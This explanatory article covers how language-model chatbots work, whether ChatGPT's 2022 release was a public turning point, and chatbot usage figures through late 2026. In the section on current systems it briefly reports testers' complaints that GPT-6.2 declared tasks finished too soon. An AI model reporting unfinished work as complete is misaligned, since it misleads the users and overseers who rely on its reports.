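# Large language models as a public turning point: adoption, opinion, and the dispute over whether crude chatbots are an early sign of faster progress

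## What a language-model chatbot is and how it works

A large language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. A chatbot is a product that lets people use such a model through conversation. The American company OpenAI released the best-known one, ChatGPT, free to the public on 30 November 2022. People have disagreed since then about what the release meant. Some see a flawed early product whose faults will shrink fast, some see a kind of system with built-in limits, and others expect the economic effects to come slowly however good the models get. Each of these positions relies on claims about how the models work.

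### One piece of text at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually common words, fragments of rarer words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

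Suppose the text so far is "She filled the kettle and". The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Text so far | Some candidates for the next token | Pick |
|---|---|---|
| She filled the kettle and | put 0.40, switched 0.25, waited 0.05 | put |
| She filled the kettle and put | it 0.85, the 0.06, on 0.03 | it |
| She filled the kettle and put it | on 0.80, back 0.12, down 0.03 | on |
| She filled the kettle and put it on | the 0.70, to 0.08, for 0.03 | the |
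| She filled the kettle and put it on the | stove 0.55, hob 0.25, counter 0.06 | stove |

The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step: 0.40 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.55, or about 0.10. Another run could have given "switched it on". "Stove" ranks high because of what the training text contained, and the model doesn't look up a fact about kettles at any step. The random draw is one reason a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions, a weakness that OpenAI (2022) listed when it launched ChatGPT.

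A model's adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, start out random. In training, the model receives real text with the next token hidden and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the true token more likely. Developers repeat this over hundreds of billions of tokens in a stage called pretraining. A model can lower its average penalty across court rulings, chemistry notes and computer programs only if its weights come to reflect grammar, a great many facts, and some of the regularities behind them. People disagree about how far this amounts to understanding.

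### From predictor to assistant

A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with four more questions instead of an answer, because exam papers are written that way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described this as a mismatch between the model's objective, predicting the next token of a web page, and the goal of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The team, at OpenAI, set out to correct this mismatch in GPT-3, the company's 2020 model.

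The team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to sample requests. The team trained GPT-3 further on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a separate "reward model" that predicts which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to raise the score. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

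The resulting models, called InstructGPT, differed from GPT-3 more than the small amount of training data would suggest. Contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the source, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. People who had produced none of the training data preferred the new models at about the same rate, which suggests that the training had not merely fitted the models to the tastes of the team's own raters. Still, as Ouyang and colleagues note, the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly the contractors and the researchers,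 rather than to any broader notion of human values.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method as InstructGPT. The main change was in the data, for which trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI showed the difference with a trick request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer treated the visit as real and described him as very excited to be there. ChatGPT's answer pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then described the visit as make-believe. Human ratings also had the unwanted effect of making the model wordy, because trainers favoured longer answers that looked thorough.

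The chat window is ordinary software that joins the conversation so far into one long text, with markers that show who wrote what. The model continues that text from the point where the assistant's reply should begin. The model's weights do not change during the conversation. The chatbot can refer back to earlier turns because the software sends them again each time.

### Why fluent answers can be false

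A confident, plausible falsehood from a language model is called a hallucination. In one example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A language model can easily predict that a day and a month will come after "his birthday is", but there is no pattern from which to predict the particular date. A model that has learned the form but not the fact will spread its probability over many dates, and the program will still pick one and write it as fluently as everything else.

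Kalai and colleagues turn the intuition into a bound. Take all plausible statements and split them into a valid set V and a much larger set of errors E. Build a test, half real statements and half random errors, and use the language model as a judge: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate of the judge) − |V|/|E| − δ

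where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is around that threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small. The reasoning is short. Every false statement that slips over the threshold carries more than 1/|E| of probability, so the model must generate such statements at least that often. Every true statement that falls below the threshold leaves probability that has to go elsewhere, and since the errors far outnumber the truths, most of it goes to errors. With birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the correction |V|/|E| almost vanishes. If the training text never mentioned the person, the judge can do no better than a coin toss, and the bound on the error rate comes close to 1. A related result concerns facts that the training text mentions exactly once: if a fifth of birthdays are like that, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays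 wrong.

This holds even when the training text contains no errors, and it doesn't depend on the model working word by word. Hallucination is still avoidable, since a system that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of human text. Kalai and colleagues, three of the four at OpenAI, argue that later training doesn't teach models to abstain when they should because of how tests are scored. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a chance *p* of being right scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0, so on average guessing never does worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess would score *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, and would beat abstaining only when *p* was above one half.

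Scoring is probably only part of the cause. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it gave other reasons why hallucination was hard to fix. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly, and human demonstrations misled it because trainers wrote answers from their own knowledge, whether or not the model had any basis for them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces the errors to pretraining, later training and use. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that human raters pass on their preference for agreement to the model, and cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. That proof is less significant in practice than it sounds, because it leaves open how rare the failures can become. The same survey of explanations also cites evidence that models contain internal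 signals of their own uncertainty that developers could use.

### Compute, benchmarks and AGI

Arguments about progress often refer to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and about four to work out the adjustment. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. A machine doing a trillion operations a second would need some 10,000 years to complete them. Compute is used to measure scale because developers can buy more of it, but it is only a loose guide to usefulness. People preferred the answers of the much smaller InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3.

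A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that people use to score and compare systems. Scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark on which a single invented citation reduces the whole submission's score to zero, the same score as a blank page. The same article covers a data analysis test on which OpenAI reports that its model answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. This is much harder than answering correctly once. A system that got every question right nine times in ten, with its errors falling at random, would pass only about 59 percent of them.

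Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, broadly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but definitions differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that needs a person to check its steps would not qualify, and perhaps neither would one that cannot do physical jobs. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels and classed that year's chatbots as "emerging AGI", the level for systems that equal or slightly surpass an unskilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks. By DeepMind's standard, AGI of a sort had already arrived with ChatGPT, but by OpenAI's it may be far off. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest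 Model* (2026). Nobody can judge that claim, or a forecast of when AGI will arrive, without knowing which definition it assumes.

### From GPT-3 to agents

| Date | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion parameters; developers gain access through a programming interface |
| Early 2022 | InstructGPT | Training on human demonstrations and rankings |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | The same method applied to conversation, in a free chat window |
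| March 2023 | GPT-4 | A stronger model that accepts images as well as text |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Long written reasoning before the answer |
| 2025 | Operator, Claude Code, GPT-5 | Agents that use a web browser or write and run code; GPT-5 combines quick answers with long reasoning |
| April to September 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 | Successive families of reasoning models |
| 9 to 18 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | New top models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days |

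Besides growing larger, language models have changed in two ways. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* places them at the core of improvements over the past two years. Developers train them largely on problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. These checks provide the source of truth that OpenAI said in 2022 its reinforcement learning lacked. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model outputs a request in an agreed format, such as to search the web or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The model still generates one token at a time, and a mistake early in the loop can spoil everything after it.

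Releases have also become very frequent. A tally by the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counts 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November. The dates of the November releases come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which took them from the companies' pages. A count like this includes cheap and minor variants, so it does not measure progress.

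At the start of December 2026, the leading systems are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, which score 65, 62 and 60 points on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as reported in Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026). The ChatGPT of 2022 returned text in a window, and users had to copy it anywhere else they wanted it. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra can operate a computer and is built for projects such as valuation workbooks and investment memos, which begin with choosing the right figures from many source files. Google says in *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) that a single prompt sets a team of cooperating agents to work on a software project, and that Gemini makes phone calls and payments for users in the United States. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that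 AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, with no immediate and widespread threat, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Experts cited by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The systems' faults have changed too. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, of unproductive loops, tasks declared finished too soon and confusing replies, and OpenAI answered that some of them had missed last-minute improvements.

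## What a public turning point is, and whether ChatGPT's release was one

A public turning point is an event after which the public's awareness, use, beliefs or political concern changes lastingly, beyond what the earlier trend would have produced. ChatGPT's release is the usual candidate in the history of AI. Whether it qualifies depends partly on which change is meant. People may learn that a technology exists, start using it, feel more or less favorable toward it, or revise their expectations of what it will do and how soon. Governments and legislatures may also start to give it their attention. These changes can happen separately and in different groups of people.

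An event is a public turning point only if it draws wide attention and something remains different after that attention fades. The public may not notice a technical breakthrough at all. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017, but few people outside the field heard of it for years. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) treats ChatGPT's release as a "focusing event", which concentrates attention on an issue and starts an argument about what it means. Such an event may not be a turning point, because the attention can fade without changing anything.

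A model that Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, fitted to people's tweets makes the difference easy to state:

V_d = α₀ + β₀d + αi_d + βi_d d + ε_d

Here V_d is a measure of attention or opinion on day d, counting from the event, and i_d is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The terms α₀ + β₀d describe the earlier trend, α is the jump at the event, β is the change in slope afterwards, and ε_d is noise. After d days the event has moved the measure α + βd away from its earlier trend. If a story fades, α is large and β is negative, so this gap soon closes, whereas after a turning point it is still there long afterwards. A year seems a fair minimum, since few news stories last that long, but there is no agreed length of time.

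### Earlier candidates

| Event | What turned, and for whom | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, a conversation program from MIT, 1966 | Awareness, among academics and later owners of home computers | Yes, as a curiosity |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats world chess champion Garry Kasparov, 1997 | Awareness, among the general public; expectations, among chess players | Mainly in chess |
| DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Go master Lee Sedol, 2016 | Political attention, in South Korea and China | Yes, there |
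| GPT-3, 2020 | Expectations and use, among researchers and developers | Yes, in those groups |
| A Google engineer claims that the company's language model LaMDA is sentient, June 2022 | Awareness, among people who followed the news | Not visibly |
| Meta's Galactica, a language model for science, November 2022 | Very little, even among researchers | No, Meta closed the demo within days |

ELIZA matched patterns in what a user typed and turned them into replies, most famously in the manner of a psychotherapist. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, meant it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and nobody used the word "chatbot" until the 1990s. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) traces how the program spread without his help. One copy, in the programming language Lisp, travelled between universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner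 of the internet. Another, in BASIC, reached the public through home computers and led to hundreds of imitations. Some early users credited the program with understanding. But it had little practical use, and there is no sign that it changed the wider public's habits or politics. The clearest change of mind was that of Weizenbaum himself, who published a book in 1976 arguing that people should never leave important decisions to computers.

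People could watch Deep Blue and AlphaGo play, but they could not use either machine. AlphaGo nevertheless had political effects. Within days of the match in Seoul, the South Korean government announced about a trillion won (some 860 million dollars) for AI research, and China published a national AI plan the following year. The effect was much weaker in Europe and the United States. A system can therefore draw political attention to AI in some countries even if most people there never use it.

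GPT-3 is the closest comparison, because ChatGPT descends from it. Miyazaki and colleagues counted about 237,000 English tweets about GPT-3 between its release in June 2020 and late March 2023, and about 1.75 million about ChatGPT in less than four months. That is roughly 230 tweets a day for GPT-3 and 15,000 for ChatGPT, or about 65 times as many. ChatGPT's fame probably prompted a good part of the GPT-3 tweets.

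In the LaMDA affair, newspaper readers could see a transcript of the engineer's conversations with the system but could not try it. Google suspended and later dismissed him, and the story dropped out of the news. The public could try Galactica, which Meta presented as a model that could store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022, *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*). Users got it to write serious-sounding essays on land squid and the health benefits of eating ground glass (*More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*). The team paused the demo after three days, on 17 November 2022 (*Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*, 2022). ChatGPT, which had the same tendency to make things up, came out 13 days later.

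### A launch from which OpenAI expected little

Staff at OpenAI called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled on a podcast by OpenAI (2025) that its working name was "Chat with GPT-3.5" until the team shortened it roughly a day before the launch. Mark Chen, the company's research chief, recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, had asked the model ten hard questions the night before and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. The staff seriously discussed whether to release it at all. An account quoted by Willison (2023) describes a betting pool on how many people would use the tool in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people used it within five days. Many employees did not realise it had launched.

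Turley first thought the dashboard was broken. On the second day he attributed the numbers to Japanese Reddit users, on the third he was sure the craze would die off, and on the fourth he thought ChatGPT would change the world. Several weeks later Sam Altman, the chief executive, said at the company Christmas party that the excitement would fade. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wrote a year after the launch that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, according to Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one*.

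Rauchfleisch and colleagues describe the same launch as a media event that OpenAI carefully staged to create spectacle. They have a point about the design, since OpenAI made the system free and easy to open and asked users to try it and report problems. But the staff's account of their surprise is more believable. Although people like to tell modest stories about their successes, and some of these memories are years old, Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, recorded much the same surprise only three months after the launch. OpenAI also behaved as if it expected few visitors. A company preparing a spectacle would have rented more servers, but OpenAI ran out of processors and database connections, and for weeks the site often showed a small poem explaining that it was down. The trade press didn't treat the launch as momentous either. The Decoder's headline, *ChatGPT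 is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, presented it as a new version of something familiar.

### Why this one drew the public

ChatGPT's underlying model was old by the standards of the field. OpenAI had finished training GPT-3.5 early in 2022, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment team, told Heaven that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that ChatGPT scored about the same as its predecessors on standard benchmarks. Leike admitted that the team did not understand why ChatGPT had spread.

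ChatGPT combined free access, instruction training and conversation, and a rough comparison with earlier systems suggests that none of these was enough alone. Free access must have mattered, since the public could not use LaMDA and people mostly met GPT-3 through products that developers had built on it. But Galactica was free and open, and people mocked it. InstructGPT followed instructions well from January 2022 but drew little notice outside the industry. Meta's BlenderBot 3, which opened to Americans in August 2022, offered free conversation with a large language model and won few admirers. With ChatGPT, someone who had never heard of a prompt could type a clumsy question, get a passable answer and ask for a better one. Schulman thought that it understood what users wanted more readily, and that they could correct it by going back and forth. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the team, said that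 adding conversational training data had a large positive effect.

With so few cases, nobody can say how much each factor contributed, and the systems differed in other ways. Meta had offered Galactica as an aid to science, where invented facts are a serious problem, while OpenAI offered ChatGPT as an experiment and listed its faults on the launch page. Users also posted screenshots of ChatGPT's poems and raps, in which made-up content does no harm. Among nearly 94,000 prompts that Miyazaki and colleagues extracted from such screenshots, one of the largest groups asked for rap lyrics.

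The effect of timing is harder to judge. Image generators had been popular since the spring of 2022 and had shown some people what AI could produce. OpenAI hurried to release something before the holidays, and Turley was glad the team had not waited two more weeks to train a better model. Rauchfleisch and colleagues also credit OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. The partnership probably helps explain why attention recovered after Christmas, but it can't explain the first surge, because Microsoft announced its new investment in January 2023, when ChatGPT had been famous for weeks.

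### How much attention, and whose

Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between its launch and 1 February 2023. They used a language model to sort the tweets by stance, and its labels matched human checkers' labels 87 percent of the time. About 51 percent of the tweets were neutral and 31 percent positive, which leaves 18 percent negative. A fifth of the users joined the discussion in the first 12 days. The number of tweets fell from mid-December and rose again in January.

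Statisticians, programmers and security analysts were among the first to join, while editors and writers tended to come later. In the statistical model, each extra unit of programming skill in a user's occupation raised the rate of joining at any given moment by about 10 percent, and each extra unit of writing skill lowered it by about 3 percent. People in occupations that rely on writing also posted fewer positive tweets. On 10 December, a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and writers and artists reacted angrily.

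The overall tone grew more critical over the two months. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that this was mostly because sceptics joined the debate, while the early enthusiasts' views changed little. The average attitude in a debate can therefore shift when hardly anybody changes their mind, so a trend in online sentiment may not reflect a turn in public opinion. Twitter's users also differ from the general public, and nine weeks is too short a period to show whether the change lasted.

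Miyazaki and colleagues studied a longer period, using a sample of tweets from May 2020 to April 2023. The number of users who posted under AI hashtags stayed level until about December 2022 and then rose steeply. Google searches for AI followed the same pattern in the United States and worldwide. Some of the growth on Twitter came from cryptocurrency promoters using a popular subject to get attention. After ChatGPT's release, "memecoins" and "binance" were among the most distinctive words in tweets about AI. General sentiment about AI showed no lasting trend. Miyazaki and colleagues also fitted their equation to individual users, counting from the day each user first mentioned a generative AI tool. More of these users tweeted about AI after that day, with a slight decline over the next 60 days, and their average sentiment did not change.

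The news media reacted even more strongly. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found that attention to AI among large English-language news sites rose tenfold in the six months after the launch, from what was already a historical high. The coverage differed in content from the conversation among users. The American magazine CJR reported experts' view that invented facts were the biggest flaw of such systems, a concern that barely appeared in the tweets Miyazaki and colleagues studied.

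### The political response of 2023

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023 and lifted the ban in May. Italy's data protection authority had OpenAI suspend the service there for most of April. By then the argument had moved from cheating and privacy to the future of the technology. In an open letter on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company about two weeks earlier. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

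On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google to speak freely about the dangers. The statement contained no specific demands of the companies, which probably made it easier for their heads to sign.

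On 16 May 2023, Altman suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license the most powerful models. In November, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable systems. Several of the people warning about AI that year had done so for years. Senators and heads of government now made time for them, and it is hard to imagine that happening without a product that politicians and voters could try for themselves. GPT-4 also contributed, though, since the pause letter proposed a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

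Mentions of AI in legislatures rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, but they were already growing quickly. Stanford University's AI Index found 1,247 mentions in legislative proceedings around the world in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, an increase of 74 percent. By 2022, the annual number had already reached about six and a half times its 2016 level, having grown around 37 percent a year. At that rate, there would have been about 1,700 mentions in 2023. The actual figure was about 28 percent higher, and growth slowed to about 21 percent in 2024. A passing remark and a bill count equally in these totals, so they may not show a change in how seriously legislators took AI.

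### Did the release only reveal a trend?

One can argue that ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 was not a turning point, because it only made the public aware of a change that was already well under way. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) called ChatGPT an overnight sensation built on decades of research. The models already existed. Google had a capable chatbot that it kept from the public, and Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back. Image generators had already made AI a popular topic in parts of the internet. One of them, Midjourney, accounts for about 350,000 of the tweets that Miyazaki and colleagues counted. European lawmakers had been working on an AI Act since 2021. If OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT, another company would very likely have released a good chatbot during 2023.

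Much of this is right, and it is a good argument against treating ChatGPT as a technical breakthrough or as something only OpenAI could have done. But the definition concerns the public, and searches for AI and the number of people posting about it were roughly level through most of 2022, even though DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all opened to users that year. Extrapolating those trends would not have predicted the levels of early 2023. The chatbots that followed don't prove that the same change was coming anyway, because Google and others rushed their products out in response to ChatGPT. An event can also be a turning point even if a similar one would have come a year later.

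The objection is stronger for some of the five things than for others. Awareness and use clearly changed, and the change lasted, with hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT every week three years later. Political attention was already growing, and the release seems to have sped it up and redirected it towards general-purpose language models. There is no sign in the tweets that people who already had a view of AI changed it in the first months. Finding out what the wider public came to believe and expect requires surveys, which reach people who never post.

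### A second turning point in 2026?

Some events of 2026 look like candidates for a public turning point, including OpenAI's announcement of the "AGI era", the American security agencies' warning about cryptography, and the progress of agents. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, titled a recent post "Three LLM inflection points in twelve months".

An inflection point for programmers may go unnoticed by most people, as GPT-3 did. Most people in rich countries have now heard of chatbots, so a second public turning point could hardly be a rise in awareness. It would have to be a change in expectations, in political attention, or in the way people use AI. The last would happen if large numbers of ordinary people began to hand whole tasks to agents. Attention to AI has also grown so much since 2022 that an event has to do more to stand out from the trend. The change might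 come from many releases and incidents rather than a single event, in which case it could matter more than ChatGPT did and still not fit the definition.

The agencies' warning is only days old and OpenAI's announcement is three months old, so any change they produced cannot yet have lasted a year. First impressions are a poor guide here. The people who built ChatGPT could see the usage figures, yet they expected interest to fade within weeks and thought the next model would be the one to cause excitement.

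## How many people use chatbots, and what the counts measure

Estimates of how many people use chatbots vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Visit totals include every time someone opens a site, so one person can add dozens in a month. Weekly and monthly user totals count the accounts or devices that were active at least once in the period. Surveys can measure whether people have ever used a chatbot, how often they use one now, and whether they use one at work.

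In March 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 2,021 American adults about their AI use in the past week on behalf of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The largest figure in this table, half of adults, is the main result in Ipsos's *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026). The other rows come from the same survey. Ipsos gave some results as shares of AI users, and multiplying those by one half gives the rows marked "about", which are shares of all adults.

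| In the past week | Share of American adults |
|---|---|
| Used any AI service | 50% |
| Used one on at least two days | about 33% |
| Used ChatGPT | 31% |
| Used an AI service on six or seven days | about 8% |
| Used one repeatedly or relied on it heavily on their busiest day | about 3% |

The share of Americans who use AI can be reported as half, counting everyone who used it in the past week, or as one in twelve, counting only those who use it nearly every day. The choice of measure also affects how far ahead ChatGPT appears to be. OpenAI claimed in 2026 that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. But Ipsos found that 21 percent of Americans had used Google's Gemini in the past week, and about one and a half times as many had used ChatGPT. Both comparisons can be right if ChatGPT's users come back more often, or if many people use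 Gemini inside Google's other products.

### Was ChatGPT the fastest-growing application?

The best-known figure for ChatGPT's early growth, 100 million users in two months, is an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS that Hu (2023) reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. The figure refers to monthly users in January 2023. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 13 million unique visitors on an average day that month. TikTok took about nine months after its global launch to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took two and a half years. The UBS analysts wrote that they could not recall a faster rise in 20 years of following the internet.

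UBS took its data from Similarweb, which estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. The New York Times reported much lower figures, more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day, from two people with knowledge of them. Willison thought the Times's number much more reliable, and people who can see a company's own records do have an advantage over a firm that extrapolates from a sample. Different definitions can't explain the gap, because each day's visitors make at least one visit each, so five million visits mean at most five million visitors, against UBS's 13 million. Timing might explain some of it, since Similarweb's daily count more than doubled between December and January. If the Times's sources had slightly old figures, the two accounts would be much closer.

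On either account, ChatGPT had tens of millions of users after two months. OpenAI's first weekly figure, 100 million in November 2023, means it had at least that many monthly users within a year of launch. It was certainly among the fastest-growing consumer applications up to that time, but the record is unproven, because the claim that it reached 100 million monthly users faster than TikTok depends on an outside estimate that may be three times too high. Meta's Threads passed 100 million sign-ups within five days in July 2023. However, people could join with their Instagram accounts, and sign-ups are a weaker measure than monthly users.

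The comparison is more reliable at a billion users. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives Facebook's time as eight and a half years. Facebook's billion in 2012 counted monthly users, an easier target than weekly users, but far fewer people were online then.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI has announced weekly user counts for ChatGPT since late 2023. The Chinese technology site IT之家 collected the figures in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

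| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| July 2025 | about 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

ChatGPT's weekly user count doubled in nine months, then in six, then in eight, and then took almost a year to grow by another half. Growth was slowest in the first half of 2026. In late July, The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI's target date for reaching a billion. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* quotes Adam Fry, OpenAI's product lead for consumers, as saying that it then gained about 200 million users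 in two months. On 2 December OpenAI again gave the figure as more than 1.2 billion. Growth may have stalled since September, or the company may be waiting for the next round number before it publishes an update. OpenAI chooses when to publish, so its figures mark milestones and are a poor guide to growth between them.

The figure of 1.2 billion comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), which promised developers access to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". Taken literally, that could include people who use only OpenAI's programming tool Codex, or the combined audience of OpenAI and its outside developers. Sam Altman removed most of the doubt when he said on stage that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). But a company can count accounts and devices more easily than people, so someone with a private and a work account might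 count twice. A person who asks one question a week also counts as much as one who uses ChatGPT all day. None of these announcements makes clear how OpenAI treats duplicates, or people who reach ChatGPT through another company's app.

Counts of paying users have a similar problem. ChatGPT's paying subscribers increased by about 70 percent to 100 million, but the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, in *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов* (2026), concluded that they had doubled from 50 million in ten months. IT之家 notes that the new figure combines personal and business subscriptions, while the February figure of 50 million included only personal ones. OpenAI also had nine million paying business users at the time.

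### What Americans report

Surveys avoid counting duplicate accounts, but they depend on people's memory and how the question is worded. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49 percent use chatbots and 24 percent do so daily. Pew has asked about ChatGPT since 2023, and its *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) gives the results by age.

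| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| 18–29 | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 27% | 41% | 55% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 17% | 25% | 37% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 6% | 10% | 19% |

The 2026 figures are not fully comparable with the earlier ones. Until 2025, Pew asked people who had heard of ChatGPT, "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" In 2026 it asked about ChatGPT and other chatbots together and reported how many people "ever use" them. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 would have answered yes to the old question but might not to the new one, while a list of products might remind others of a chatbot they had forgotten using. Nobody can tell how much of the ten-point rise comes from the change in the question, but it probably doesn't account for all of it, since use rose much more among people in their thirties and forties than among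 the youngest adults.

Pew found that 49 percent of adults had ever used a chatbot, yet two weeks later Ipsos found that 50 percent had used an AI service in the past week alone. Past-week use should be lower than any use, and Ipsos's margin of error of about two points isn't enough to explain why it wasn't. The figures are probably so close because Pew asked about chatbots, while Ipsos showed people a list of "AI services" that included Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI, which many people encounter inside other software. In Pew's survey, more adults read the AI summaries above search results (60 percent) than said they had used a chatbot.

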